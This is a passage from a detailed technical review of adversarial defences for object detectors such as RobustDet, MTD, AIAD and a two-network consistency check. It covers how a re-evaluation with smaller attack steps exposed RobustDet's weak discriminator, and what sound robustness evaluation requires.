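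Work on classifiers with separate normalisation layers suggests that the adversarial weights should substantially limit RobustDet's robustness. In Xie and Yuille's experiment, separate layers made the network no more robust than training on adversarial images alone. If detectors behave similarly, even a perfect discriminator should not make RobustDet much more robust than a well-trained adversarial SSD. Its 12-point lead over MTD would then need another explanation, such as better starting weights or an attack that was too weak.

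Later evidence suggests that wrong weights are the more serious weakness. Li and colleagues found that the discriminator worked only when the perturbations were large. Wrong weights may therefore have reduced accuracy only slightly in the 2022 tests, but eliminated almost all of it under a better attack.

### What the ablations can and cannot separate

In an ablation, researchers remove one component and train again to see what it contributed. Dong and colleagues removed the triplet loss that trains the discriminator to separate clean and adversarial images, and in another version the reconstruction loss. The results on VOC were:

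| Version | Clean | Classification attack | Localisation attack | CWA | DAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RobustDet without the discriminator loss | 74.9 | 37.3 | 44.9 | 37.9 | 51.8 |
| RobustDet | 75.4 | 41.5 | 45.2 | 42.4 | 52.0 |
| RobustDet* without the reconstruction loss | 74.6 | 27.5 | 41.8 | 28.6 | 55.9 |
| RobustDet* | 74.8 | 45.9 | 49.1 | 48.0 | 56.6 |

Without the discriminator loss, the score falls by 4.2 points under the classification attack, from 41.5 to 37.3, and by 4.5 points under CWA. The clean score and the scores under the other two attacks barely change. Dong and colleagues attribute the drop to the discriminator confusing clean and adversarial images more easily without this loss.

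That may be true, but the ablation changes both how the kernels are mixed for each image and what the kernels learn. The detection loss still trains the discriminator, so 37.3 is not the score of a detector without one. Without pressure to keep its outputs apart, the discriminator probably gives the two kinds of image more similar mixtures throughout training, so the stored kernels specialise less. The 4.2-point difference could come from more images getting the wrong weights, from worse weights, or from both.

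More surprisingly, RobustDet still scores 37.3 under this attack without the loss that is supposed to keep the two kinds of image apart. That is 8.2 points above MTD's 29.1, so about two thirds of RobustDet's lead remains. The extra kernels and the differences in starting weights and training images may each account for some of this lead.

Removing the reconstruction loss has a much larger effect, lowering mAP from 45.9 to 27.5 under the classification attack. The CFR module as a whole, however, adds 4.4 points to plain RobustDet. The ablated version keeps the rest of the module, including the random features and the loss that pulls them towards a standard normal distribution. These parts alone lower mAP by 14.0 points relative to plain RobustDet, and adding reconstruction then raises it by 18.4.

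The damage probably arises because the remaining loss pushes the features towards a fixed distribution without requiring a clean image and its adversarial copy to have similar features. The DAG result does not fit this explanation. Under DAG, the version without reconstruction scores 55.9, 3.9 points above plain RobustDet and almost level with the full module, so reconstruction adds little to the module's defence against this attack.

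Neither ablation measures the two sources of the gap separately. CFR could make the adversarial features easier to use once the weights are right, or make the detector more tolerant of a wrong mixture, and its effect on robust mAP would look the same either way.

### Why reconstruction helped on VOC but not on COCO

CFR raised robust mAP on VOC by between 3.9 and 5.6 points, depending on the attack. Dong and colleagues attribute CFR's failure on COCO to VGG16's limited capacity. Features used to rebuild an image have to preserve details that detection may not need. The backbone may have room for both tasks with VOC's 20 classes, but on COCO, which has 80 classes and more complex scenes, reconstruction competes with telling the classes apart.

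To test this, Dong and colleagues repeated the comparison on the part of COCO that covers VOC's 20 classes:

| Version | Clean | Classification attack | Localisation attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without CFR | 13.3 | 6.4 | 6.3 |
| With CFR | 11.7 | 7.2 | 6.9 |

With fewer classes, CFR did improve robustness, as the explanation predicts, but only by 0.8 and 0.6 points, and clean accuracy fell by 1.6 points. The scores are also strangely low for an easier task, given that RobustDet reached 36.7 on all 80 classes. The scoring program may still have averaged over 80 classes and counted the missing 60 as zero. In that case, the clean score without CFR would be about 53 on the 20 classes present. Dong and colleagues do not explain the low scores.

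A more direct test would keep all 80 classes and use a larger backbone. If capacity is the problem, CFR should then help on COCO as well.

Tuning is another possible cause. On VOC, RobustDet scored 45.9 under the classification attack with the CFR module at the layer Dong and colleagues chose, 41.8 with it at an earlier layer, and 42.6 with it at a later one. The last two scores are hardly better than the 41.5 RobustDet reached without CFR. Since the position matters this much, the best layer for VOC may not be the best for COCO. The paper also gives a single set of loss coefficients for both datasets.

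### Results by class

An average over 20 classes hides large differences. The supplement gives average precision for every VOC class, and these ten cover the range:

| Class | SSD clean | MTD clean | MTD, classification attack | RobustDet clean | RobustDet, classification attack | RobustDet gap | RobustDet*, classification attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane | 81.4 | 57.3 | 49.1 | 80.4 | 64.2 | 16.2 | 59.6 |
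| Sofa | 78.9 | 58.8 | 51.6 | 75.3 | 56.6 | 18.7 | 60.5 |
| Car | 85.4 | 71.2 | 47.6 | 84.7 | 60.6 | 24.1 | 53.9 |
| Person | 78.0 | 57.7 | 41.1 | 77.1 | 50.7 | 26.4 | 55.6 |
| Boat | 69.4 | 28.7 | 14.8 | 66.3 | 38.7 | 27.6 | 27.4 |
| Bottle | 50.2 | 19.7 | 10.6 | 46.0 | 14.1 | 31.9 | 18.4 |
| Potted plant | 49.3 | 20.8 | 4.0 | 46.5 | 12.8 | 33.7 | 11.9 |
| Cat | 87.5 | 48.1 | 36.0 | 85.2 | 44.7 | 40.5 | 62.7 |
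| Sheep | 75.5 | 32.5 | 10.9 | 73.3 | 15.7 | 57.6 | 29.2 |
| Cow | 83.0 | 37.9 | 11.9 | 79.9 | 21.8 | 58.1 | 24.9 |

The MTD columns probably come from a retrained version, since they average 31.0 under attack across all 20 classes, not the published 29.1. Dong and colleagues released their own code for MTD and CWAT because neither had public code.

On clean images, RobustDet stays within 5.0 points of the undefended SSD in every class, and for buses it is 0.3 points better. MTD's losses on clean images vary much more between classes. Dong and colleagues single out boats and bottles, which lose 40.7 and 30.5 points, but cows and sheep lose more, at 45.1 and 43.0 points.

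RobustDet's accuracy varies far more between object classes under attack than on clean images. It retains 80% of its clean score for aeroplanes but 21% for sheep. The gap between clean and attacked scores can also be misleading. For sheep, the gap is only 21.6 points for MTD and 57.6 for RobustDet, but RobustDet scores higher both on clean images and under attack.

Zhang and Wang named small objects and visually confusing classes as the hard cases for MTD. Bottles and potted plants are often small, and the undefended SSD has trouble with them even on clean images. It detects cows and sheep well on clean images, but not under attack. Their resemblance to other animals may make their labels easy to change, although horses, which resemble cows, still score 49.8 with RobustDet.

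Adding CFR raised the score under the classification attack for 15 of the 20 classes, with the largest gain for cats (18.0 points). It lowered the score for aeroplanes, boats, buses, cars and potted plants. The score for boats fell the most, by 11.3 points, and it also fell by 8.7 points under the localisation attack. A user who mainly needs to detect boats would do better with plain RobustDet, even though RobustDet* has the higher mAP.

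## The re-evaluation that reduced RobustDet's robust mAP to below one

In 2023, Li and colleagues repeated RobustDet's VOC test with the code and trained weights released by Dong and colleagues. They kept the perturbation budget at ε = 8 and used the same 20 steps, but cut the step size from 8 to 2. RobustDet's mAP under the classification attack fell from 41.5 to 0.7. *IEEE Transactions on Information Forensics and Security* published the study in 2025.

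Li and colleagues also retrained SSDs with the older methods and attacked them in the same way:

| SSD version | Clean | Classification attack | Localisation attack | CWA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 76.2 | 1.3 | 5.3 | 1.4 |
| RobustDet | 75.4 | 0.7 | 3.9 | 1.0 |
| MTD | 55.3 | 19.6 | 38.1 | 19.6 |
| CWAT | 54.2 | 21.0 | 38.5 | 20.4 |
| Adversarial training on the summed loss | 54.8 | 20.7 | 37.7 | 20.3 |

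RobustDet scored slightly below the undefended SSD under all three attacks, so there is no sign that the defence gave any protection. The gaps of 0.4 to 1.4 points do not show that it does harm, because different groups trained the two networks.

The new scores also reverse the ranking of RobustDet and MTD under the classification attack. RobustDet led by 12.4 points in the 2022 figures but now trails by 18.9, although it is still 20.1 points ahead on clean images. An undefended SSD now scores higher than RobustDet on both clean and attacked images, so RobustDet is never the better choice, however many images are attacked.

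MTD and CWAT kept a useful share of their accuracy, but they did no better than plain adversarial training on the summed loss, which scored within 1.1 points of them under every attack. These detectors were retrained, so the difference between MTD's 19.6 here and its published 29.1 reflects changes in training as well as in the attack, whereas for RobustDet only the attack changed.

The clean score of 75.4 shows that Li and colleagues tested plain RobustDet, since RobustDet* scored 74.8. They give no scores for RobustDet*, the COCO models or DAG. RobustDet* has the same discriminator design and probably shares the weakness, but its robustness to small attack steps is unknown.

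A smaller step doesn't give the attacker any extra freedom, because every pixel value still has to stay within 8 of the original. The scores of 41.5 and 0.7 are both upper bounds on the same network's worst-case mAP, and 0.7 is the tighter bound.

### How a large step hid the weakness

According to Li and colleagues, MTD, CWAT and RobustDet had been tested only with single-step attacks and with PGD whose step size equalled the perturbation budget. The main text of the RobustDet paper gives the budget and the number of steps but not the step size.

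There was no common convention at the time. *Using Feature Alignment Can Improve Clean Average Precision and Adversarial Robustness* (2020), for example, tested object detectors with attacks of k steps, each of size ε/k. That rule has a different drawback, because a pixel value that starts at the original can reach the limit only if every step goes in the same direction.

Li and colleagues compared step sizes of ε/10, ε/4, ε/2 and ε, and chose ε/4 because it did the most damage. This followed the practice of AutoAttack, the standard benchmark for image classifiers. They did not run AutoAttack itself because it is slow on object detectors and some of its attacks work only on classifiers.

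A large step size limits the values an attack can give each pixel. If a pixel starts at 100 and the budget is 8, it may end up anywhere from 92 to 108. A step of 8 takes it to 92 or 108. From 108, another upward step leaves it at 108 after projection, and a downward step returns it to 100. However many steps the attack takes, the pixel can only be 92, 100 or 108. (If the attack starts from a random point, a few other values are possible until the pixel first reaches a limit.) With a step of 2, the pixel can take any of the nine even values from 92 to 108.

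In a full image, this happens to 270,000 values at once. After one step of 8, nearly all of them have changed by the full budget. The attack cannot produce an image in which every value has changed by 2 or 4.

This matters if the discriminator responds only to large changes. As an illustration, suppose that the detector's loss depends on this one pixel as follows:

| Pixel value | Weights in use | Loss | Change that would raise the loss |
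|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Clean | 1.0 | Increase |
| 102 | Clean | 5.0 | Increase |
| 104 | Mostly clean | 6.0 | Decrease |
| 106 | Adversarial | 1.8 | Increase |
| 108 | Adversarial | 2.0 | Increase |

A step of 8 takes the pixel from 100 to 108. The loss at 108 is only 2.0 and still rises with the pixel value, so the attack stays at the limit and the defence looks strong. Steps of 2 take the pixel to 102 and then 104, where a further increase would lower the loss. The attack then alternates between 102 and 104, where the loss is 5.0 or 6.0.

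These numbers are invented, but they fit the conclusion Li and colleagues drew from examining RobustDet, that its discriminator "can only work on large perturbation magnitudes". Li and colleagues do not report how often the discriminator chose the wrong weights, so their explanation is less certain than the scores.

The training images may have caused this blind spot. Dong and colleagues describe much the same attack settings for training and testing. If the training attack also took steps of 8, nearly every pixel value in the adversarial images changed by 8 or not at all, so the discriminator was not trained to detect fainter perturbations.

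Small perturbations can sharply reduce the accuracy of a detector whose weights were trained on clean images. Zhang and Wang's undefended SSD lost almost all its accuracy at a budget of 2. In *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, the accuracy of an undefended Faster R-CNN tested on driving scenes fell more slowly, from 30.2 to 25.4 at a budget of 2, 18.7 at 4 and 4.2 at 8. Even with this slower decline, a discriminator that reacts only near the full budget misses smaller perturbations that already do substantial harm to accuracy.

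Dong and colleagues tested RobustDet with FGSM and with 5, 10 and 20 steps of PGD, and found it robust each time. They took this, together with the results under CWA and DAG, as evidence that it could withstand attacks somewhat different from those in training. But if each PGD step equals the budget, extra steps only move each pixel among the same three values, and FGSM is a single step of that size, so these tests varied the number of steps but not their size.

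### Dependence on the discriminator

A defence that chooses weights for each image is only as robust as the component that chooses them. If RobustDet's discriminator treats an adversarial image as clean, the detector processes it with weights barely trained against attacks.

Such a mistake does more damage the further RobustDet's triplet loss pushes the two kernel mixtures apart in training, because the kernels for clean images then learn less about resisting attacks. Classifiers with separate normalisation layers have the same weakness when an adversarial image goes through the layers meant for clean images.

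The new score of 0.7 allows a rough estimate of how often the discriminator failed. Suppose RobustDet would score 20 under the classification attack if every image received the adversarial weights, about the same as ordinary adversarial training. Then at most 3.5% of the images received the right weights, even if the misjudged images added nothing to the score.

Alternatively, the adversarial weights themselves may fail against small steps, though another of Li and colleagues' experiments makes this less likely. They trained one Faster R-CNN on adversarial images made with steps as large as the budget, and another on images made with ten steps of 2. Under the small-step classification attack, the two scored 32.2 and 32.4 respectively. Both started from an adversarially trained backbone, which RobustDet did not have, but the result suggests that large training steps alone do not make an ordinary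 detector vulnerable to small-step attacks.

Li and colleagues reduced RobustDet's robust mAP to 0.7 by maximising the detector's usual losses, with no extra term for misleading the discriminator. An attack with such a term might lower the score further, but by at most 0.7 points.

Networks designed to recognise adversarial images had failed in this way before. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten methods for flagging adversarial images sent to a classifier and defeated all of them. One method, like RobustDet's discriminator, trains a second neural network to tell clean images from adversarial ones, although this network takes its input from the classifier's inner layers instead of the image.

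That network flagged 99% of images made by simple attacks. Carlini and Wagner then switched to a stronger attack, still aimed only at the classifier. The best version of the network they could train flagged 81% of these images, and wrongly flagged 28% of clean ones. When they aimed the attack at both networks, it defeated the method completely. The average ℓ2 length of the perturbation rose from 0.169 to 0.227, which was still too small to see.

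Keeping the second network secret may not help much. In a test on handwritten digits, Carlini and Wagner trained their own copy of another such defence on separate data and attacked the copy. The resulting images fooled the original 98% of the time, the same rate as without the defence, with perturbations only 4% larger.

RobustDet's discriminator has a somewhat easier task than these networks because it never rejects an image. If it misclassifies a clean image as adversarial, the detector may lose some accuracy but still returns boxes. Missing an adversarial image is just as harmful in both designs, since the detector then processes it with weights that have little or no resistance to attack.

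### Why recognising adversarial images is hard

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proved that detecting whether someone has tampered with an image is closer in difficulty to labelling the image correctly than it may seem.

The proof concerns classifiers that may reject an image instead of labelling it. Such a classifier is robust on an image at budget ε if it labels the clean image correctly and, for every allowed perturbation, either rejects the image or gives the right label. Tramèr showed how to turn it into a classifier that never rejects and is robust at half the budget. For ε = 8, the new classifier receives an image whose pixel values are within 4 of the original, and works as follows:

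1. Run the rejecting classifier on the image. If it returns a label, use that label.
2. If it rejects the image, search all images within 4 of the received one for an image that it accepts, and use the label of that image.

There is always an image for the search to find, because the clean original is within 4 of the received image and the rejecting classifier accepts it. Any image the search finds is also within 4 of the received image, and so within 8 of the original. The rejecting classifier is robust at 8, so it correctly labels any image it accepts within that distance. By the same reasoning, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

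Tramèr also proved a converse. A classifier that is robust at ε/2 becomes a rejecting classifier that is robust at ε if it rejects any image with a neighbour within ε/2 that it labels differently. The rejecting classifier's clean accuracy is only guaranteed to match the original classifier's accuracy under attack, because it may also reject clean images close to a change of label.

These results give a way to check whether a claimed success is plausible. Tramèr applied the first result to 14 published methods for recognising adversarial images. In 12 cases, the published scores implied a classifier far more robust than any then known. One method, for instance, had a claimed accuracy of 75% on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 budget of 2.9, which implies a classifier with the same accuracy at a budget of 1.45. The best classifier then known reached 30% at that smaller budget. Tramèr's main explanation is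 that most of the methods had been tested only against fixed attacks, not adaptive ones.

Results for defences with mathematical guarantees match the theory much better. On CIFAR-10, a certified method that could reject images had a guaranteed accuracy of 37% at ε = 8, and a certified classifier that could not reject them had 39% at ε = 4.

The same check can be applied to RobustDet's discriminator. If it recognised every harmful perturbation within a budget of 8, a user could pair it with an ordinary classifier, reject every image it flagged, and use Tramèr's construction to get a classifier robust at a budget of 4 that lost almost no clean accuracy. This would be far better than any classifier that adversarial training has produced, so one should be very sceptical of a discriminator that appears to work this well. However, RobustDet's published score of 41.5 did not require a perfect discriminator,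 so the theorem could not have refuted it.

The theorem has several limits. The search in step 2 is far too slow to run with a deep network, so recognising adversarial images quickly might still be easier than classifying them quickly. Tramèr doubts that the extra computation matters much, because the evidence suggests that a lack of training data limits robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power does. Methods that can reject images also benefit from the halved budget, because robustness is easier to achieve at 4 than at 8.

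The proof also depends on a measure of distance in which two changes of at most 4 add up to at most 8. The usual measure of an adversarial patch, a small area that the attacker may change at will, lacks this property. The proof also covers classifiers that give each image one label, so a version for object detectors would have to account for boxes, missed objects and mAP.

### Warning signs in the evaluation

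Earlier defences had also looked stronger than they were because they were tested with weak attacks. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted by a leading machine-learning conference that year. Seven relied on what they call obfuscated gradients, which are missing, random or otherwise of little use to an attacker. Attacks that follow such gradients fail even though harmful perturbations exist. Using better attacks, Athalye and his colleagues defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly.

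RobustDet is a slightly different case, because ordinary PGD defeated it using the network's own gradients. The problem in the original test was the step size.

Thermometer encoding, one of the seven defences, is a closer parallel. It converts each pixel value into a row of zeros and ones. Combined with adversarial training, it appeared to reach 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10, but Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 30%, below the roughly 50% that adversarial training reached without the encoding. They explain that the network had trained against a weak attack and could not adapt to a stronger one. RobustDet also scored lower than plain adversarial training once the attack improved.

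Athalye and colleagues list several signs that an attack is failing to find harmful perturbations that exist:

- A single-step attack does more damage than one with many steps.
- Attacks without access to the network do more damage than attacks with access.
- Random sampling finds harmful images where an attack using gradients finds none.
- A larger budget does not reduce accuracy further.
- Some accuracy remains even when the budget is unlimited.

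Testing RobustDet at a range of budgets might have revealed the problem. At a budget of 2, even steps as large as the budget would produce only faint perturbations, which the discriminator might have missed. If RobustDet had then scored below 41.5, its published mAP at a budget of 8, the published result would have been clearly wrong. Every image allowed at a budget of 2 is also allowed at 8, so the worst-case mAP cannot rise with the budget.

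A sound evaluation should therefore vary the step size and the budget as well as the number of steps, and treat the lowest score found at or below a given budget as the best estimate of robustness at that budget. Athalye and colleagues also recommend adaptive attacks, and argue against artificial limits on the attacker's computing power because they don't consider a defence more robust if it only makes adversarial images slower to find.

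They also recommend that researchers release their code and trained networks. Dong and colleagues did both, which allowed others to find the error. Li and colleagues also examined a defence for panoptic segmentation, a task in which a network assigns every pixel to an object or a type of background. They suspected that its creators had also used a weak attack, but they could not test the defence itself because the code and the defended network were not available. They therefore compared the two attacks on an undefended network, where the original attack reduced the quality score to 12.3 and their own reduced it to 1.5.

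### Whether retraining could repair the discriminator

Dong, Wei and Lin do not appear to have published a reply to the re-evaluation. In November 2025, their public code page contained no response to it and no version of RobustDet trained with smaller steps.

Other researchers have retrained the design at least once. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* describes a Faster R-CNN with RobustDet's discriminator and convolution layers. The paper reports 40 attack steps and a budget of 16 but omits the step size, and it does not cite Li and colleagues. It therefore cannot show whether training with smaller steps would fix the weakness.

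*GAT* (2019) offers some evidence that the step size used in training matters for this kind of network. It used adversarial training to teach networks to recognise adversarial images. These networks did not become robust with the step size that Mądry and colleagues had used for a robust classifier, but with a suitable one, much stronger attacks could not significantly reduce their performance. However, one of the 12 implausible claims on Tramèr's list appears to come from this work. The claim is at least 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 budget of 1.7, while the best known classifier reached 66% at half that budget.

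Training RobustDet with smaller steps would require its discriminator to separate almost identical images. If it failed, clean and adversarial images would receive similar mixtures of kernels, and RobustDet would behave much like an ordinary adversarially trained detector with extra kernels. It would then probably lose much of its clean accuracy, as MTD and CWAT do. If the discriminator did learn to separate the training images, an attacker could still look for perturbations that it misses, so the retrained detector would need to be tested against a new adaptive attack. Dong and colleagues released their training code, so other researchers could run the experiment.

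## RobustDet's convolution in Faster R-CNN, compared with flagging attacked images

In *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, Cong Chen, Jean-Philippe Monteuuis and Jonathan Petit of Qualcomm retrained a version of RobustDet built into a Faster R-CNN for driving scenes. The modification raised mAP under attack from 0.18 to 6.2, but lowered it on clean images from 30.2 to 19.8. The researchers prefer to leave the detector unchanged and flag an image as attacked when the detector's output disagrees with a second network's.

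### The modified Faster R-CNN

The images come from BDD100k, a collection of 100,000 road scenes in varied places and weather. The standard detector's backbone is ResNet50, a 50-layer network. Chen, Monteuuis and Petit replaced each of its convolution layers with a dynamic layer that stores four kernels. A ResNet18 discriminator controls how the kernels are mixed. They do not mention adding RobustDet's reconstruction module, so their result seems to be for plain RobustDet.

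They attacked 1,000 validation images with 40 steps of PGD on the summed classification and localisation loss. The budget was ε = 16, twice that of most VOC tests. Each detector faced adversarial images made against it. In the results below, the last three columns are for the modified detector:

| Objects | Standard, clean | Standard, attacked | Modified, clean | Modified, attacked | Clean cost | Gap | Retained fraction |
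|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 30.2 | 0.18 | 19.8 | 6.2 | 10.4 | 13.6 | 31% |
| Small | 12.4 | 0.07 | 8.1 | 2.4 | 4.3 | 5.7 | 30% |
| Medium | 34.6 | 0.24 | 22.4 | 7.3 | 12.2 | 15.1 | 33% |
| Large | 54.4 | 0.33 | 36.7 | 11.9 | 17.7 | 24.8 | 32% |

The standard detector has a gap of 30.0 points between clean and robust mAP, and retains 0.6% of its accuracy under attack. The modification more than halves this gap, but much of the reduction comes from a 10.4-point drop in clean mAP. Robust mAP rose by 6.0 points.

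The modified detector loses about a third of the standard detector's clean accuracy at every object size, and the attack then removes about two thirds of the rest. Large objects lose the most points only because they start with the highest scores. One would expect such similar relative losses if training had weakened the detector overall, rather than at one part of the task.

By the same rough averaging as before, the modified detector outperforms the standard one only if more than about 63% of images are attacked. On the 2022 figures for SSD, the threshold was about 5%. At an attack budget of 2, the standard detector scored higher under attack than the modified detector did on clean images, and at a budget of 4 it scored only 1.1 points lower than that. On these figures, the modification could help only against fairly strong attacks.

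### What the test leaves open

Chen, Monteuuis and Petit note that the modified detector's clean mAP "is not high", and that adjusting the training parameters could improve both its clean and its robust score. This is plausible, because clean mAP fell by only 2.0 points when Dong and colleagues put RobustDet into a Faster R-CNN. Dong and colleagues used a different dataset and attack budget, but training probably explains part of why Chen, Monteuuis and Petit's loss was five times as large.

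It is hard to tell what went wrong, because the paper does not describe the training. Its appendix explains RobustDet's components and discusses the 2022 results, but does not specify the starting weights, the adversarial images used in training, the length of training, or whether the discriminator had its triplet loss.

The attack's step size is also unreported. If each of the 40 steps was as large as the budget, smaller steps might reduce the 6.2 to almost nothing, as Li and colleagues found with the SSD version. If the steps were small, 6.2 would be modest evidence that retraining can repair the discriminator.

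The test also used a perturbation budget of 16, the largest in the Qualcomm study, which should suit a discriminator that responds mainly to large perturbations. The group also tested its standard detectors at budgets of 1, 2, 4 and 8, but reports the modified one only at 16. Scores at the smaller budgets would show whether the discriminator still misses faint perturbations.

### Flagging images on which two networks disagree

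The Qualcomm group's own defence runs a second network on the same image. This network performs instance segmentation, which means that it marks the exact pixels of each object and labels the object. On a clean image, its results mostly match the detector's boxes. An attack usually damages the two outputs in different ways, so they stop matching. The system checks for this as follows:

1. Run the detector and the segmentation network on the image.
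2. Match each detected box to a segmented object if the two overlap by more than a set amount, such as an IoU of 0.5, and have the same label.
3. Calculate the fraction of the detector's objects that have a match, $C_{det}$, and the same fraction for the segmentation network, $C_{seg}$.
4. Combine the two fractions into a consistency score C, and flag the image if C is below a threshold.

The score is the harmonic mean of the two fractions. If M is the number of matches, and $N_{det}$ and $N_{seg}$ are the numbers of objects each network found, it simplifies to

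$$C = \frac{2\,C_{det}\,C_{seg}}{C_{det}+C_{seg}} = \frac{2M}{N_{det}+N_{seg}}$$

Suppose the detector finds 10 objects in a clean image, the segmentation network finds 9, and 8 of them match. The score is 16/19, or 0.84. If an attack makes the detector report 40 objects and the segmentation network 12, with 4 matches, the score drops to 8/52, or 0.15. A threshold of 0.5 would separate the two images. Unlike RobustDet, this defence needs no adversarial images for training.

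Chen, Monteuuis and Petit tested all 30 pairings of six detectors with five segmentation networks. They measured each pair's performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a random attacked image has a lower consistency score than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Every pair had an AUC above 0.85, and most were above 0.95.

The best pairs, which reached 0.999, were two very similar networks. This is surprising because an attack on one network usually harms similar ones too. For instance, the attack on Faster R-CNN also reduced the mAP of Mask R-CNN, a segmentation network with the same backbone, from 19.8 to 1.5. But the two networks made different mistakes, and Faster R-CNN detected far more false objects, especially riders and motorcycles.

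The group says dissimilar pairs score lower because attacks transfer poorly between them and so cause less disagreement. That can't be the whole explanation, since an attack that ruins one network's output but not the other's should make the two disagree strongly. Dissimilar networks also agree less on clean images, which makes a low score less informative. Mask2Former, one of the segmentation networks, outputs many false objects even without an attack.

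Weaker attacks are harder to flag because they cause less disagreement between the two outputs, but a perturbation that leaves the outputs in agreement has often done little damage. RobustDet's discriminator can also miss attacks, and this matters more because a missed attack can leave the detector with almost no correct boxes.

### Whether 99.9% and 19% are comparable

The paper reports a detection rate of 99.9% for the pair of Faster R-CNN and Mask R-CNN, and 19% for the Faster R-CNN with RobustDet's convolution, but the two rates measure different things. The pair's rate is the share of attacked images it flags. RobustDet does not flag images, so Chen, Monteuuis and Petit compared its output with the true boxes and labels, and counted an image as a success if the consistency score was above the threshold. RobustDet therefore had to find most of the objects in an image, while the pair only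 had to flag the image.

The result would reverse if the tasks were swapped. Under the same attack, the pair's detector scored 0.18 mAP and its segmentation network 1.5, so both would rarely find enough objects to pass RobustDet's test. RobustDet would score zero at raising alarms. The 19% also includes failures unrelated to the attack, since a detector with a clean mAP of 19.8 would miss many objects anyway. The paper does not give its pass rate on clean images.

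RobustDet also faced a more demanding attack, which targeted the modified detector itself. The attack on the pair targeted only its detector, not the segmentation network.

A fairer test would count an attacked image as a success if the system either finds the objects or raises an alarm, and would also count false alarms on clean images. The pair would probably still beat this version of RobustDet easily. It keeps the standard detector's clean score of 30.2 mAP, except on images it wrongly flags, and a warning is more useful than an unflagged output with 6.2 mAP. But the paper gives no false-alarm rate alongside the 99.9%. At 20 images per second, a 1% false-alarm rate would mean one false alarm every five seconds on average.

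The value of an alarm also depends on what the car can do next. According to the paper, a camera is the only sensor that can read traffic signs and lane markings, so other sensors cannot fully replace a flagged image. An attacker who fails to mislead the car could still deprive it of its camera by setting off the alarm. In a road test with a printed adversarial stop sign, the system detected the attack and logged the alarm but did not pass it to the driving software.

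An alarm could instead switch the car to an adversarially trained detector. This would be RobustDet's idea with a different discriminator. Accuracy under attack could then be no higher than the backup detector's.

The comparison of costs is more straightforward:

| System | Size | Images per second |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN with RobustDet's convolution | 643 MB | 11 |
| Standard Faster R-CNN and Mask R-CNN together | 350 MB | 20 |

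Mask R-CNN is essentially a Faster R-CNN with an extra branch for outlining objects, so each network probably takes up about half of the 350 MB. RobustDet's convolution would then make a Faster R-CNN three to four times as large, which is hard to reconcile with the "slight" increase Dong and colleagues described. The increase is inherent in the design because the detector has to store every kernel.

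The low speed may be easier to fix. Mixing kernels takes little computation and ResNet18 is small compared with the detector, so some of the delay may come from an inefficient implementation.

### An attack on both networks

An attacker who knows about the second network can target it too. Chen, Monteuuis and Petit first tried a joint attack, which maximises the sum of the two networks' losses. They then added a term that rewards agreement:

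$$L_{total} = \beta\,L_{con} + (1-\beta)(L_{det}+L_{seg})$$

Here $L_{con}$ is the cosine similarity between the two networks' candidate objects before non-maximum suppression. A larger β shifts the attack's weight from damage to agreement.

| Attack | Detector mAP | Segmentation mAP | Consistency score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.8 | 19.8 | 0.91 |
| On the detector | 0.04 | 7.1 | 0.10 |
| On the segmentation network | 18.2 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
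| On both | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| On both, rewarding agreement | 1.2 | 2.7 | 0.52 |

The last attack makes the outputs much more consistent while still removing nearly all of both networks' accuracy. The AUC fell as β rose, and was 0.95 at β = 0.995. The group takes this as evidence that the defence still works.

At an AUC of 0.95, many attacked images can still go undetected. If the consistency scores of clean and attacked images followed normal distributions with equal spread, a threshold with 1% false alarms would catch only 50% of attacked images at an AUC of 0.95, compared with about 98% at 0.999. The clean scores in the table match a different pair, in which RetinaNet, a one-stage detector, replaces Faster R-CNN. The results therefore do not show how well the pair with the 99.9% detection rate would do against this attack.

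A stronger attack may exist, because the agreement term compares the networks' raw candidates rather than the final objects that determine the consistency score, and the group acknowledges that its loss could be improved. An attacker might also try to hide every object from both networks. C would then be zero divided by zero, and the system could not treat every empty output as an attack, because a clean image of an empty road also produces one.

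### AIAD: recognising weak and strong attacks

In *Adversarial intensity awareness for robust object detection*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2024) kept RobustDet's general approach but trained the discriminator to classify each image as clean, weakly attacked or strongly attacked. Dynamic convolution then adjusts the kernels accordingly. Their detector, AIAD, is an SSD without batch normalisation. For training, they attacked the classification loss and the localisation loss with several steps of PGD and kept the image with the higher loss, as MTD does.

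Cheng and colleagues made the change because they found that RobustDet performs poorly when PGD takes only two or three steps, according to *Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection* (Thunuguntla, Tadepalli and Raffa, 2025). Dong and colleagues had found RobustDet robust to a single step that used the full budget, which suggests that Cheng and colleagues used smaller steps in this test. With steps of 2, two steps change a pixel by at most 4. Poor performance against such small changes would fit Li and colleagues' conclusion that the discriminator misses faint perturbations.

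Liang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Object Detectors in the Open Environment*, list AIAD's scores at ε = 8 with 20 steps of PGD, next to those of RobustDet*:

| Dataset | Detector | Clean | Classification attack | Localisation attack | CWA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC | RobustDet* | 74.8 | 45.9 | 49.1 | 48.0 |
| VOC | AIAD | 77.2 | 51.1 | 47.9 | 49.0 |
| COCO | RobustDet* | 36.0 | 20.0 | 19.0 | 19.9 |
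| COCO | AIAD | 37.7 | 20.1 | 19.7 | 20.3 |

On VOC, AIAD gains 5.2 points under the classification attack and loses 1.2 under the localisation attack. On COCO, its gains under attack are all below one point. Its clean score on VOC is only 0.3 points below the undefended SSD's, although Thunuguntla and colleagues put the decrease at 2%. On COCO, its clean score is 4.3 points lower, a drop of about 10%.

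Neither survey gives the step size behind these scores. The RobustDet* figures are the ones reported in 2022, from tests with steps as large as the perturbation budget. Unless AIAD's scores also come from large steps, the two detectors faced different attacks and the comparison is unsound.

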